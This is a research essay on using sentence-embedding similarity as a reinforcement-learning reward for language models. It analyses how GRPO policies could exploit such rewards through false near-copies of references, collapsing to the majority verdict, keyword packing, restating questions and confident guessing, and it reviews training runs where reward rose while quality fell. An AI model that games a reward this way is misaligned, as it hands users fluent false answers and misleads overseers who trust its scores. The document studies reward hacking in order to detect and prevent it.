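The collapse didn't reduce accuracy there, because all three tokens were correct. An embedding reward could give "30 days" and "90 days" similar scores, both well above those for vague answers. A policy that starts out giving one of them six times out of ten would then tend to give it every time, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy might improve on questions the policy usually gets right and fall on those it usually gets wrong, leaving the overall average much the same. The remaining errors would be harder to spot, because asking the question several times would no longer produce different answers.

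### How a policy can imitate references it never sees

One objection is that the policy sees only the question, not the reference answer, so it should rarely produce near-copies of that answer.

The policy can learn to imitate the references without seeing them, because the references in a dataset usually have a lot in common. One team or one language model may have written all of them. Answers that resemble their shared style score slightly higher, so over thousands of questions the policy learns the references' typical vocabulary, length and tone. Suppose most of the Copernicus references state a rule in one sentence that begins "Copernicus will". The policy can learn this pattern and fill in the details itself. If it fills in the wrong number, the answer is still nearly identical to the reference and can score high.

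A short calculation shows what the policy gains from this. Suppose several reference answers are plausible for a question, with unit-length embeddings e₁, e₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. An answer with the unit-length embedding e then has an average reward of

e · (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …)

The answer with the highest average score is the one whose embedding points towards the mean embedding of the plausible references. What the references share remains in that mean, while the facts on which they differ partly cancel out, so the policy gains most from learning what the references have in common.

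A policy can earn a high score by always giving the most common verdict. Suppose 80% of the references state that a practice complies with the rules and 20% state that it doesn't, and that an otherwise identical answer with the wrong verdict scores 0.94. A policy that always answers "complies" averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.94, or 0.988, while a perfect policy averages 1. Never examining the question therefore lowers the average reward by only 0.012, compared with 0.20 under a pass/fail grader.

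In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO to classify medical texts from the MIMIC collection came to over-predict the most common class, and its performance collapsed. Part of the remedy was to draw equal numbers of training examples from each class. OpenAI likewise advises customers to balance skewed data or give more weight to rare cases. The policy in the paper was rewarded for correct labels. An embedding reward should make over-prediction worse, because wrong verdicts lose so little reward.

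### Restating the question and packing in keywords

A good reference answer usually repeats much of the question. A policy can therefore earn some similarity by restating the question, as in "You are asking how soon Copernicus will remove deleted content from its system", which makes no claim about the deadline. It could also fill its answers with words that references on the subject tend to contain, such as "retention", "deletion" and "servers".

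Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested such tricks on search encoders. They put a question or its keywords at the start of unrelated passages or jumbles of random words, then measured how often the result ranked among the five best matches in a collection of millions of passages. They also asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each text was.

| Text | In the top five with BGE-base | Rated highly relevant by GPT-4o |
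| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated passage, question added once | 1.6% | 0% |
| Unrelated passage, question added three times | 42.9% | 0% |
| Jumbled words, question added three times | 74.6% | 0% |
| Unrelated passage, keywords added three times | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| Jumbled words, keywords added three times | 42.9% | 0.4% |
| Relevant passage, one unrelated sentence added | 34.2% | 97.9% |

Adding the question once hardly helped the unrelated passages. But a policy's answers are already on topic and only need to outscore a few other answers to the same question, which is far easier than reaching the top five among millions. The last row of the table suggests that a language model judge has a different weakness. Repeated questions or keywords almost never misled GPT-4o, but it still gave high marks to relevant passages that contained an irrelevant sentence.

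Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested several of these biases separately by changing one feature of a text at a time. The encoders generally gave higher scores to texts that used the question's spelling of a name, repeated the name more often, put the relevant sentence first, or left out surrounding material. All else being equal, most encoders also preferred a text that contained the answer to one that didn't, but this preference was often weaker than the others.

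In their hardest test, the biases combined to favor a text without the answer over one that contained it. For a question about the publisher of the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one text repeated the game's name and mentioned its mixed reviews. The other correctly named the publisher, but in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. Across 250 such pairs, the eight models scored the text with the answer higher only 0.4% to 8% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence with a wrong answer to the text without the answer, the models scored that text higher every time.

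The danger for a reward is smaller than that test suggests, because a policy seldom surrounds its correct answers with facts about another subject. The test also compares questions with documents, whereas an embedding reward compares two answers. The biases towards matching spelling and repeated names should still carry over to some extent, and both would reward a policy for sounding like the reference.

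For this reason, we predict that a policy would learn to restate questions or pack in keywords. Wang and colleagues, whose reward compares a guessed instruction with the real one, found that some responses did begin by repeating the instruction. This was fairly rare, and many of these responses were good. A simple rule can detect verbatim repetition, but a paraphrased question is harder to catch.

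There is better evidence that policies find surface tricks that raise their reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a policy that earned extra reward on maths problems for using word sequences that its other answers lacked. It often did this by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

Keyword packing has a natural limit because words that the reference lacks pull the answer's embedding away from it. Repetition can be limited by the design of the reward. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's steps with those of a successful run and gives credit for each reference step only once. A grader could likewise give credit for each sentence of a reference answer only once, so that repeating a point would earn no more than making it once.

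### Confident guesses and hedged answers

When the policy doesn't know the deadline, the honest response is to say so. But "I could not find a deadline for this" is worded quite unlike the reference, while a sentence with an invented deadline may differ from it by one number. In the measurements by Hoche and colleagues, answers with the wrong key fact had an average cosine of 0.91 with the correct ones. Suppose the admission scores 0.80 and a guess has one chance in four of being right. The guess then averages

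0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.91 ≈ 0.93

A pass/fail grader also encourages guessing, because a correct guess scores 1, while a wrong guess scores 0, the same as when the policy admits it doesn't know. Under the embedding reward, even a wrong guess scores higher than admitting it doesn't know, so the policy would learn to guess even if it never guessed correctly.

GRPO may add to the problem. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same weight as a carefully reasoned answer. If a policy answers a four-option question 16 times, guessing should produce about four correct answers. If only one is correct, it was quite possibly a guess, but GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.87.

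They trained a small Qwen model with a modified algorithm that gives every correct answer the same weight. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test, but fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, where the model must produce the answer itself. This pattern fits their explanation, though they infer the guessing from accuracy. Both algorithms used a correctness reward, so confident guessing under an embedding reward is still a prediction. Training on questions that the policy can't answer, with references that say so, could limit it.

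Hedging could raise the score in a different way. Suppose the reference is equally likely to say 30 days or 90 days, and the two versions have a cosine of 0.91 with each other. Picking one gives an average of (1 + 0.91)/2, or 0.955. An answer whose embedding lay exactly halfway between them would have a cosine with each of

√((1 + 0.91) / 2) ≈ 0.977

The halfway answer would be the better choice until the policy was about 75% sure of one number. A pass/fail grader that rejected hedges would never reward that answer.

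The embedding of a real hedged sentence is unlikely to fall exactly halfway between those of the two answers it combines. "Copernicus will remove deleted content within 30 days, or in some cases 90" contains extra words, which move the embedding in other directions and could easily lower the score by more than the 0.022 that hedging could gain. The possible gain is even smaller in a long answer, where a wrong number barely changes the score. Hedging is the habit discussed here that I would least expect a policy to learn from cosine similarity alone. A grader can also catch it fairly easily by extracting the numbers and rejecting any answer that gives more than one deadline.

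### Generic prose, length and fluency

"Copernicus takes data protection seriously and handles deleted content in line with its policies" makes almost no specific claim, but it is on topic and would match many of the references fairly well. By the averaging argument above, such a sentence is a reasonable choice when the policy is uncertain of the details. A specific answer in the reference's wording should still score higher, even if it is false, so vague answers are most likely where the policy can't predict that wording. Subtracting similarity to an average text, as Pappone and colleagues did, directly limits this behavior.

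With some encoders, longer answers get closer to the average text. Using BGE-base, Liu and Shu found a correlation of 0.60 between the logarithm of a comment's length and its cosine with the mean embedding. In an extreme example from *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), repeating the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" 100 times each raised the cosine between them from 0.06 to 0.42.

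Other studies found that length had little effect on the score, or that longer texts scored lower. In Liu and Shu's tests, cutting comments to different lengths barely affected all-mpnet-base-v2, whose average cosine stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no trace of length in the embeddings of 4,410 examples strong enough to change the cosine much. The encoders that Fayyaz and colleagues studied gave longer documents lower scores. A policy might therefore learn to pad its answers under one encoder and shorten them under another. Comparing the average length of answers before and after training would reveal either change.

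Fluency also seems to raise scores slightly. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite documents with varying degrees of randomness, producing versions that were more or less predictable but nearly the same in meaning. Search encoders tended to score the more predictable versions higher, and this effect was statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of encoder and dataset after adjusting for differences in meaning. The effect was weak, but GRPO can amplify a weak preference if the answers in a group are otherwise alike. Training would then probably favor smooth, conventional prose, which is harmless in itself but makes wrong answers more convincing. This too is a prediction, since the study measured search scores and did not train a policy on them.

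### What slows the drift

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model is normally the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, multiplied by a coefficient β. A standard result gives the balance between such a penalty and a reward. If one answer scores higher than another by a gap g, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by at most

exp(g / β)

Pappone and colleagues used β = 0.05. A raw cosine gap of 0.05 would then give an exponent of 1 and multiply the odds of a near-copy by 2.7. A near-copy that the starting model wrote 5% of the time would appear about 12.5% of the time, so the restraint is substantial.

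But GRPO weighs the penalty against advantages, and in a group of only paraphrases and near-copies, the two differ in advantage by at least 2. This makes the exponent at least 40, so the penalty would hardly prevent the near-copy from displacing the paraphrase.

The KL penalty works much better against strange text. If a policy always gives an answer that the starting model would give with probability q, the penalty over the whole answer is β ln(1/q). With β = 0.05, this is only 0.15 for a near-copy that the starting model would write once in twenty tries. For a jumble of keywords with a probability of one in 10²⁶, it is about 3, which is usually more than the jumble could gain in reward. The penalty therefore tends to block the crudest tricks and let through fluent false answers, which are harder to notice.

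An already accurate policy is better protected. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the speed of change depends on how common the wrong answers are. If the rewards take only two values, one for each kind of answer, the speed is proportional to

[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

where p is the share of wrong answers. At p = 5%, the drift is about 12 times slower than at 50%, and at 1% it is about 127 times slower. With groups of eight, 92% of groups would contain no wrong answer at all when p is 1%. The drift speeds up as errors become more common, so a short run may end before much has happened, while a longer run with the same reward goes badly wrong.

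Pappone and colleagues used several of these protections. They fine-tuned their model on the task before running only 1,000 GRPO updates, trained a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and gave a separate reward for choosing the right option. They still warned that a policy could game the reward in ways they hadn't foreseen.

Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), these three popular training algorithms differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation. Omitting the division can help because dividing by a small standard deviation makes updates disproportionately noisy for questions whose scores vary little, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing the division raised the win rate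 of a policy trained on a learned reward model with continuous scores from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The change made little difference with pass/fail rewards on maths problems.

With an embedding reward, removing the division would weaken the updates but wouldn't change which answers training reinforces. In the group of two paraphrases and two near-copies, the advantages would shrink to −0.025 for the paraphrases and +0.025 for the false near-copies.

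## What happened when models were trained on embedding rewards

None of the training runs described below shows a policy learning to negate or falsify its answers. This is weak evidence that policies don't learn to do so, because the researchers seldom checked for false statements and several added a second reward that discouraged errors. Some policies did exploit similarity rewards in other ways, or got worse at the task while the reward rose.

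### Explaining exam answers

Pappone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions from Italian medical school entrance exams and explain its choices. They first trained it on textbooks and worked examples, then ran 1,000 GRPO updates with six answers per question. Tutors had written the reference explanations.

The reward was the unweighted sum of four scores. The first was the cosine similarity between the policy's explanation and the tutor's, minus similarity to an average text. The second gave 1 point for choosing the right option, the third gave 1 point for using the required tags, and the fourth rewarded reasoning before answering. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies with ROUGE-L (a word-overlap metric) or a language model judge in place of the cosine, and one with both the cosine and ROUGE-L.

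Three language models then compared the policies' explanations in pairs, without being told which policy wrote each one. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| Training | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO with the embedding reward | 1554 |
| GRPO with the embedding reward and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Textbooks only | 1504 |
| Textbooks and worked examples | 1485 |
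| GRPO with a language model judge | 1481 |
| Baseline model | 1467 |

The 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula. The judges looked for logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, so an obvious mistake should have lost an explanation some votes. But nobody counted the false statements. The paper bases its claim that the embedding reward made explanations more faithful on the judges' preference.

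The three policies chose the right option about equally often, with an accuracy of 0.581 for the embedding reward and 0.580 for both ROUGE-L and the judge, compared with 0.465 for the baseline model. All three earned the same point for the right option, so this result is very weak evidence of what the cosine would have done alone. Training without any reinforcement learning also beat the baseline.

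The explanations had less protection than the final answers. When all six answers to a question give the same option, the point for correctness cancels out and the cosine can determine most of the update. An explanation that reached the right option through a false statement would then lose little reward. The results don't show whether this happened, because the researchers measured the accuracy of the choices but not of the explanations.

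### Tibetan translation and headlines

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their reward combined a rescaled cosine similarity with a simple rule that checked whether the output stayed in the right script, but it did not check correctness. They had trained the encoder contrastively on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs with in-batch negatives, which did little to train it to register a "not" or a wrong number.

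The researchers first gave each policy ordinary fine-tuning on a small sample, which was 5,000 sentence pairs for translation. They then trained it with GRPO for one pass through the remaining data, about 90,000 examples for translation and 15,000 for headlines. They also fine-tuned a separate model on all the data without reinforcement learning.

| Model | Translation, BLEU-4 | Translation, embedding similarity | Headlines, ROUGE-L | Headlines, embedding similarity |
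| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.395 | 0.559 | 0.220 | 0.577 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.452 | 0.716 | 0.253 | 0.640 |
| Supervised on all the data | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.310 | 0.650 |

BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which both measure wording shared with the reference, rose even though neither was part of the reward. This suggests that the improvement was not just an artifact of the encoder.

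More surprisingly, supervised training beat reinforcement learning on embedding similarity, which the reward was meant to raise. The policy had evidently stopped far short of the highest reward available. I therefore read little into the absence of false near-copies, since the training may not have optimized the reward enough to produce them.

GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, preferred the policy trained on the embedding reward in 51.2% of headline comparisons and the supervised model in 35.1%. For translation, it preferred the policy in 33.5% of comparisons and the supervised model in 59.2%. This is roughly what one would expect if the reward taught general meaning better than exact content, because a headline can be good in many ways while a translation has to match its source. But the policy's translations were also much further from the references on every measure, so the policy may simply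 have learned less. Neither comparison separates errors in names, numbers or negation from other faults.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether learning Tibetan would damage the model's Chinese. Reinforcement learning preserved it better than supervised training did. After translation training, the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 46.97 on a Chinese reading test, and the supervised model averaged 41.82.

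When the researchers left out the script check, the policy frequently mixed Tibetan and Chinese in one output. They had expected this, because a multilingual encoder places translations close together, so a half-translated sentence can keep much of its score. They treat it as reward hacking. Their comparison of rewards for translation is less clear:

| Rewards used in training | Embedding similarity afterwards |
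| --- | --- |
| Embedding and script check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and script check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.231 |

The table has no row for the embedding reward alone, which is the most relevant case here. Reward hacking also doesn't explain the last row well. Its similarity of 0.231 is less than half the model's score before reinforcement learning, but similarity should have risen if the policy mixed languages because the encoder rewarded it. Unless the researchers measured similarity with a different encoder, that run looks more like a training failure than reward hacking.

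### Rewards that match token by token

BERTScore is closely related to the embedding reward, but it compares individual tokens instead of one vector per text. It pairs each token in the answer with the most similar token in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two average similarities. A wrong number is then one poorly matched token instead of a small shift in a pooled vector. Because it is only one token among many, an answer that nearly copies the reference can still score high.

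In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used BERTScore as a GRPO reward for long answers. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 29,500 prompts from three collections, including one from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They also tried two other rewards, ROUGE-L and their own model, PrefBERT, which they trained on rated answers to score an answer against a reference. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated answers from the larger models without knowing which model had written them.

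| Training | 1.5B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| Supervised on the references | 14.6% | 14.1% | 13.4% |

Training on BERTScore made the smaller model much worse. On the Reddit questions, its share of answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 49.2% to 0.9%. GPT-4 rated the larger model slightly lower after training, while the average human rating barely changed, going from 3.21 to 3.23.

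During training, the larger model's BERTScore reward rose by 0.25, while the quality of its answers did not change or fell slightly. Li and colleagues call the rise minimal and suggest that the training signal was too weak. I doubt this because the smaller model collapsed, and a weak signal should have left it roughly where it started. GRPO's rescaling can also turn small differences in reward into large updates.

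Poor references may partly explain the low ratings. Supervised training on them lowered the smaller model's average rating from 3.21 to 2.57, and training with BERTScore lowered it to 2.47. Perhaps the model learned to write like the references and GPT-4 rated the result poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model did badly after supervised training but not after training with BERTScore.

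The larger models trained on BERTScore and ROUGE-L also tended to give generic answers. When a prompt asked them to sort machine learning, natural language processing and robotics into categories, they often wrote a standard definition of each instead. A similarity reward could be expected to encourage such safe, on-topic prose. The study doesn't report whether the answers became less accurate, because GPT-4's rating combined factuality with relevance, clarity, conciseness and completeness.

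Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, come closer to measuring that. Their model tries to reconstruct a short text from the internal activation that a language model produced when it read the text. To test the result, a second model answers questions using only the reconstruction, and a judge compares its answers with the original. Some questions are about the gist and others about a detail, such as an event's place in a numbered series.

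The researchers trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs instead of a reward computed during training. For each text, the model wrote eight reconstructions. The researchers used the best-scoring one as the preferred output and the worst-scoring one as the rejected output. Training then made the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Score used to choose the pairs | BERTScore afterwards | Gist | Detail |
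| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore slightly reduced how well both kinds of content were preserved, by 0.007 and 0.003. These drops are too small to mean much, given that the gains from the study's main reward varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Training on BERTScore didn't raise the BERTScore itself, so the policy failed to learn from the reward rather than gaming it.

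Training on BERTScore failed even though the researchers kept a pair only if the preferred text matched the original's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected text did. This filter may have prevented factual errors that BERTScore alone would have caused, so the run can't show how training on BERTScore without the filter affects factual accuracy.

In the other two rows, training on the questions made the reconstructions preserve content much better while BERTScore fell by 0.06 to 0.08, so someone who watched only BERTScore would have stopped the better runs.

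### Captions, templates and a hotel review

Researchers used embeddings as rewards well before GRPO. In *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, O'Neill and Bollegala (2019) trained image captioning models to match human captions. Their best reward used InferSent, an early sentence encoder, with a scoring layer trained on human similarity ratings, so it was not a plain cosine similarity.

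They compared it with a model trained on BLEU, using COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Two embedding-based measures rose from 73.1 to 80.3 and from 71.9 to 82.6. BLEU-4 fell from 34.6 to 31.2, as expected when a model is no longer trained on BLEU. CIDEr, another measure based on shared wording, rose from 93.4 to 105.7, so the improvement wasn't limited to measures that resemble the reward. However, all of these metrics compare a caption with other captions rather than directly with the picture.

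A year later, *BERT as a Teacher* (Schmidt and Hofmann, 2020) set a harder task. The model had to write sentences like those in a collection of novels, with no question or image to work from. The reward compared each word's embedding with typical embeddings of the same word in the novels, using a formula based on distance instead of cosine.

When trained on this reward alone, the model kept repeating function words and punctuation. The researchers thought this happened because these tokens are embedded differently from other words. They then mixed BLEU with the embedding reward, which they gave a weight of 0.25.

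Training on the mixed reward produced fluent sentences, but very few kinds of them. Direct speech made up 95% of the output, compared with 40% of the sentences in the novels. With BLEU alone as the reward, the share was 99%, so the narrowing seems to come mostly from reinforcement learning rather than the embeddings. The narrowing did not show up in an automatic fluency check, because GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) was 118 on the mixed reward's output, close to the 111 on real sentences.

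The most striking collapse happened in machine translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) further trained already trained translation models on one metric at a time. For each sentence, the model produced 12 candidate translations, and the update favoured those with the highest metric scores.

One of the metrics was BLEURT, a neural network that takes a translation and its reference and predicts how people would rate the translation. When the researchers trained an English-to-German model on it, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to translate all sorts of sentences into a clumsy German passage about a hotel's good location and helpful staff. Two almost identical versions of the passage accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the passage 0.87 when the reference was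 "123" and 0.90 when it was "a".

The training data contained many hotel reviews, so such text was easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT failed to penalise it. Another neural metric, BARTScore, led a German-to-English model to write "Mallorca!" over and over.

A plain cosine reward is less likely to fail in this way. If a policy gives the same answer to every question and all embeddings have length 1, its average reward is the dot product of that answer's embedding with the mean embedding of the references. This average can't exceed the length of the mean embedding, which was 0.81 for sentence-t5-large on Wikipedia sentences. BLEURT has no such limit because its final layer can give any pair of texts a high score. With cosine, an answer on the right subject should usually score higher than a stock answer, since even contradictory answers to the same question averaged 0.91 with this encoder.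 On a narrow set of questions, the mean embedding would be longer, so a stock answer could average more than 0.81.

BERTScore behaved much better than BLEURT in the same study. On English to German, it peaked after only 100 updates, up 0.7%, while the neural translation metrics COMET and UniTE rose by about 4% to 5%. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 updates. The model apparently found little to exploit in BERTScore, but it also learned little from it. Combining BERTScore with BLEURT stopped the hotel reviews, as did mixing BLEURT training with enough ordinary supervised training.

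### Captions trained on CLIP

The clearest failures of a plain cosine reward come from models trained to raise the cosine similarity between a caption and an image. CLIP embeds both, so the image takes the place of the reference answer. In *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a GPT-2 model learned to write text for images this way. Its reward was the cosine multiplied by 50, minus 10, so a cosine of 0.2 earned nothing and 0.3 earned 5 points.

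In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), a captioning model trained on such a reward produced partly incoherent captions. For a photograph of aircraft at an airport, the caption began with rows of planes parked outside a terminal and then lapsed into "motion position area motionn". A caption for a street scene with cyclists ended in similar nonsense. The captions contained a good deal of relevant detail, and the CLIP reward apparently did not penalize the nonsense.

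Adding a reward for grammar fixed most of this. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", and CIDEr rose by 60 points. The grammar reward doesn't measure whether the caption is true, so it can improve the language without making the description more accurate.

In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024), models trained on a CLIP-based score did best on that score, but a model trained on a different reward did better on versions of the score that also compare the caption with human captions. Reporting only the training metric would have hidden this difference.

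These failures were easy to notice, because a caption ending in "motionn" or a hotel review in place of a translation is obviously wrong. False near-copies read like good answers unless the reader knows the facts. A training run could produce many of them without the researchers noticing, so the lack of reported cases isn't good evidence that they don't occur.

### Tracking accuracy as the reward rises

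The most useful experiment would train a policy on an embedding reward alone and measure factual accuracy throughout. None of the runs above does this. Researchers have made the measurement with other kinds of reward, and two cases show how much a reward can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure.

Process reward models score each step of a maths solution. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), GRPO training against one such model raised the reward from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never rose above 3% to 4%. With a second reward model, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy dropped to zero.

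The researchers then tested how much of the gain came from style. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain had depended on wording. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing but didn't produce right answers, so a wrong solution can get a higher reward through its content as well as its style.

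The second case is closer to an embedding reward because it uses similarity to a human reference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to critique answers before judging them. Part of the reward measured how closely its critiques matched human-written ones, and another part depended on the outcome. A prompted language model computed the similarity, so no cosine was involved.

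At first, the similarity measure counted how many of the human points the model had covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its performance on benchmarks. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised unmatched points. After longer training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and the similarity reward kept climbing while the outcome reward fell.

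That divergence appeared only late in an extended run. Pappone and colleagues stopped after 1,000 updates, and Zhang and colleagues made a single pass through their data. If an embedding reward causes a similar problem late in training, both runs may have been too short to show it.

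## What training with hard negatives fixes

An embedding reward can penalise an error only if the error changes the embedding enough, so one fix is to retrain the encoder on the errors it tends to miss. Developers do this by adding hard negatives to contrastive training, typically a false near-copy of each sentence. The method works well on errors like those in the training data, but results on other errors vary. None of the studies below used the improved encoder as a reward to train a policy, so all the evidence comes from fixed texts.

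### One triplet through the loss

In the basic contrastive loss, each text aᵢ has a partner bᵢ, and the partners of other texts in the batch serve as negatives. The extended loss also gives each text a hard negative cᵢ:

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) + exp(cos(aᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ) ]

Suppose a is the Copernicus reference answer, b is the correct paraphrase and c is the near-copy with "not". As in the earlier illustrations, b has a cosine of 0.85 with a, and c has 0.95. The batch holds 1,023 other triplets, whose texts all have a cosine of 0.2 with a, and the temperature is 0.05.

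Without hard negatives, the loss is about 0.002, which leaves the encoder almost nothing to gain. With them it is 2.13, because the near-copy counts for e², or about 7.4, times as much as the paraphrase in the denominator. Training then pushes the near-copy away and pulls the paraphrase closer with almost equal force. If the paraphrase stayed at 0.85, the loss would fall as follows:

| Cosine of the near-copy | Loss |
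| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 2.13 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.02 |

The pressure has mostly gone once the paraphrase leads by 0.2. Hoche and colleagues use a simpler loss that sets this lead explicitly:

L = max(0, cos(a, c) − cos(a, b) + 0.2)

An encoder can reduce either loss by using any feature that separates the paraphrase from the near-copy. If every hard negative contains "not" and no other text does, the encoder can do this by detecting that one word. It would then also push away the true sentence "Copernicus will not keep deleted content beyond 30 days". What an encoder learns about negation therefore depends on how varied the triplets are.

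### Why random negatives are not enough

Nearly all modern encoders are trained contrastively, but a random batch rarely contains both a text and its contradiction. The matching pairs don't help much either, because many link a question to a relevant passage, and a passage that denies a claim is as relevant to a question about it as one that affirms it.

Hoche and colleagues measured what different negatives contribute. They wanted to detect when a language model is unsure, by sampling 20 answers to a question and using an encoder to check whether the answers agree. Their score is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, so guessing gives 0.5. They trained the same encoder on the same questions in several ways:

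| Training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the encoder's original training | 0.679 |
| Matching answers only | 0.650 |
| Negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Using answers to other questions as negatives gave only about a third as much improvement as using wrong answers to the same question. Topic is usually enough to separate answers to different questions, but not two answers to the same question.

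### From NLI contradictions to negated near-copies

Supervised *SimCSE* (2021), an influential method for training sentence encoders, took its hard negatives from NLI datasets. For each sentence, annotators had written one that was definitely true given the original, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *SimCSE* used the true sentence as the positive match and the false one as the hard negative. Adding the false sentences raised the encoder's score on human similarity ratings from 84.9 to 86.2. *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) later replaced the annotators' sentences with generated ones.

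That gain shows that the embeddings improved in general, but it is weak evidence about negation, because the similarity scale has no score for contradiction. Annotators could also write contradictions without reusing the original wording. If a sentence describes a man playing the guitar, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and an encoder can separate the two by their content words. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), the widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 had NLI data among its billion training pairs. It still does no better than chance on a harder negation test described below.

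Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained on pairs of nearly identical sentences instead. Their dataset, CANNOT, has about 17,000 negated pairs. Most are Wikipedia claims paired with false versions, kept only if the two sentences shared most of their words. The researchers also ran a program they wrote to add or remove "not" in sentences from online reviews. A paraphrasing model then reworded each sentence without changing its meaning. Including every pair in both orders brought the total to 68,780 pairs, half negated and half equivalent.

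They trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on this data and some human-rated translations to produce NegMPNet. On held-out pairs from the same mixture, its cosine scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. This is better than it looks because the negation pairs are rated only 0 or 1, so even an encoder that perfectly separated the pairs rated 0 from those rated 1 would reach only about 0.87.

When Truong and colleagues later tested encoders on CANNOT, NegMPNet scored 0.69 and the original all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.35. An encoder from Jina AI scored 0.31, although its training had also included negated sentences.

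Ordinary metrics can fail badly by giving a negated sentence a high score. In a talk on the same work, Anschütz and colleagues negated the proverb about an apple a day. BERTScore gave the negated version 0.98 and COMET gave it 0.81. They also used commercial encoders to compare a sentence about liking rainy days with its negation. The cosine was 0.95 with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an older model than the one in OpenAI's cosine grader, and 0.99 with an encoder from Cohere. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that commercial encoders share the weakness.

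### When the correct answer uses new words

Some paraphrases in CANNOT barely change the original sentence. One turns "Ray Charles is legendary" into "Ray Charles is a legend". A grader has the harder task of choosing between a false near-copy and a true answer in quite different words.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* on intent encoders, which chatbots use to work out what a customer wants. Each test case has a request ("I want to order a pizza"), another request with the same intent ("I need pizza") and a negation of the first ("I don't want to order pizza"). The encoder passes if the original is closer to the second request than to the negation. The original request corresponds to the reference answer, and the negation is a near-copy of it.

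They took about 250,000 customer utterances from public datasets and had a language model write hard positives and hard negatives for them. With the encoder instructor-large, the results before and after training were:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original request against another with the same intent | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Original request against an indirect one ("I am really hungry") | 3.3% | 20.4% |

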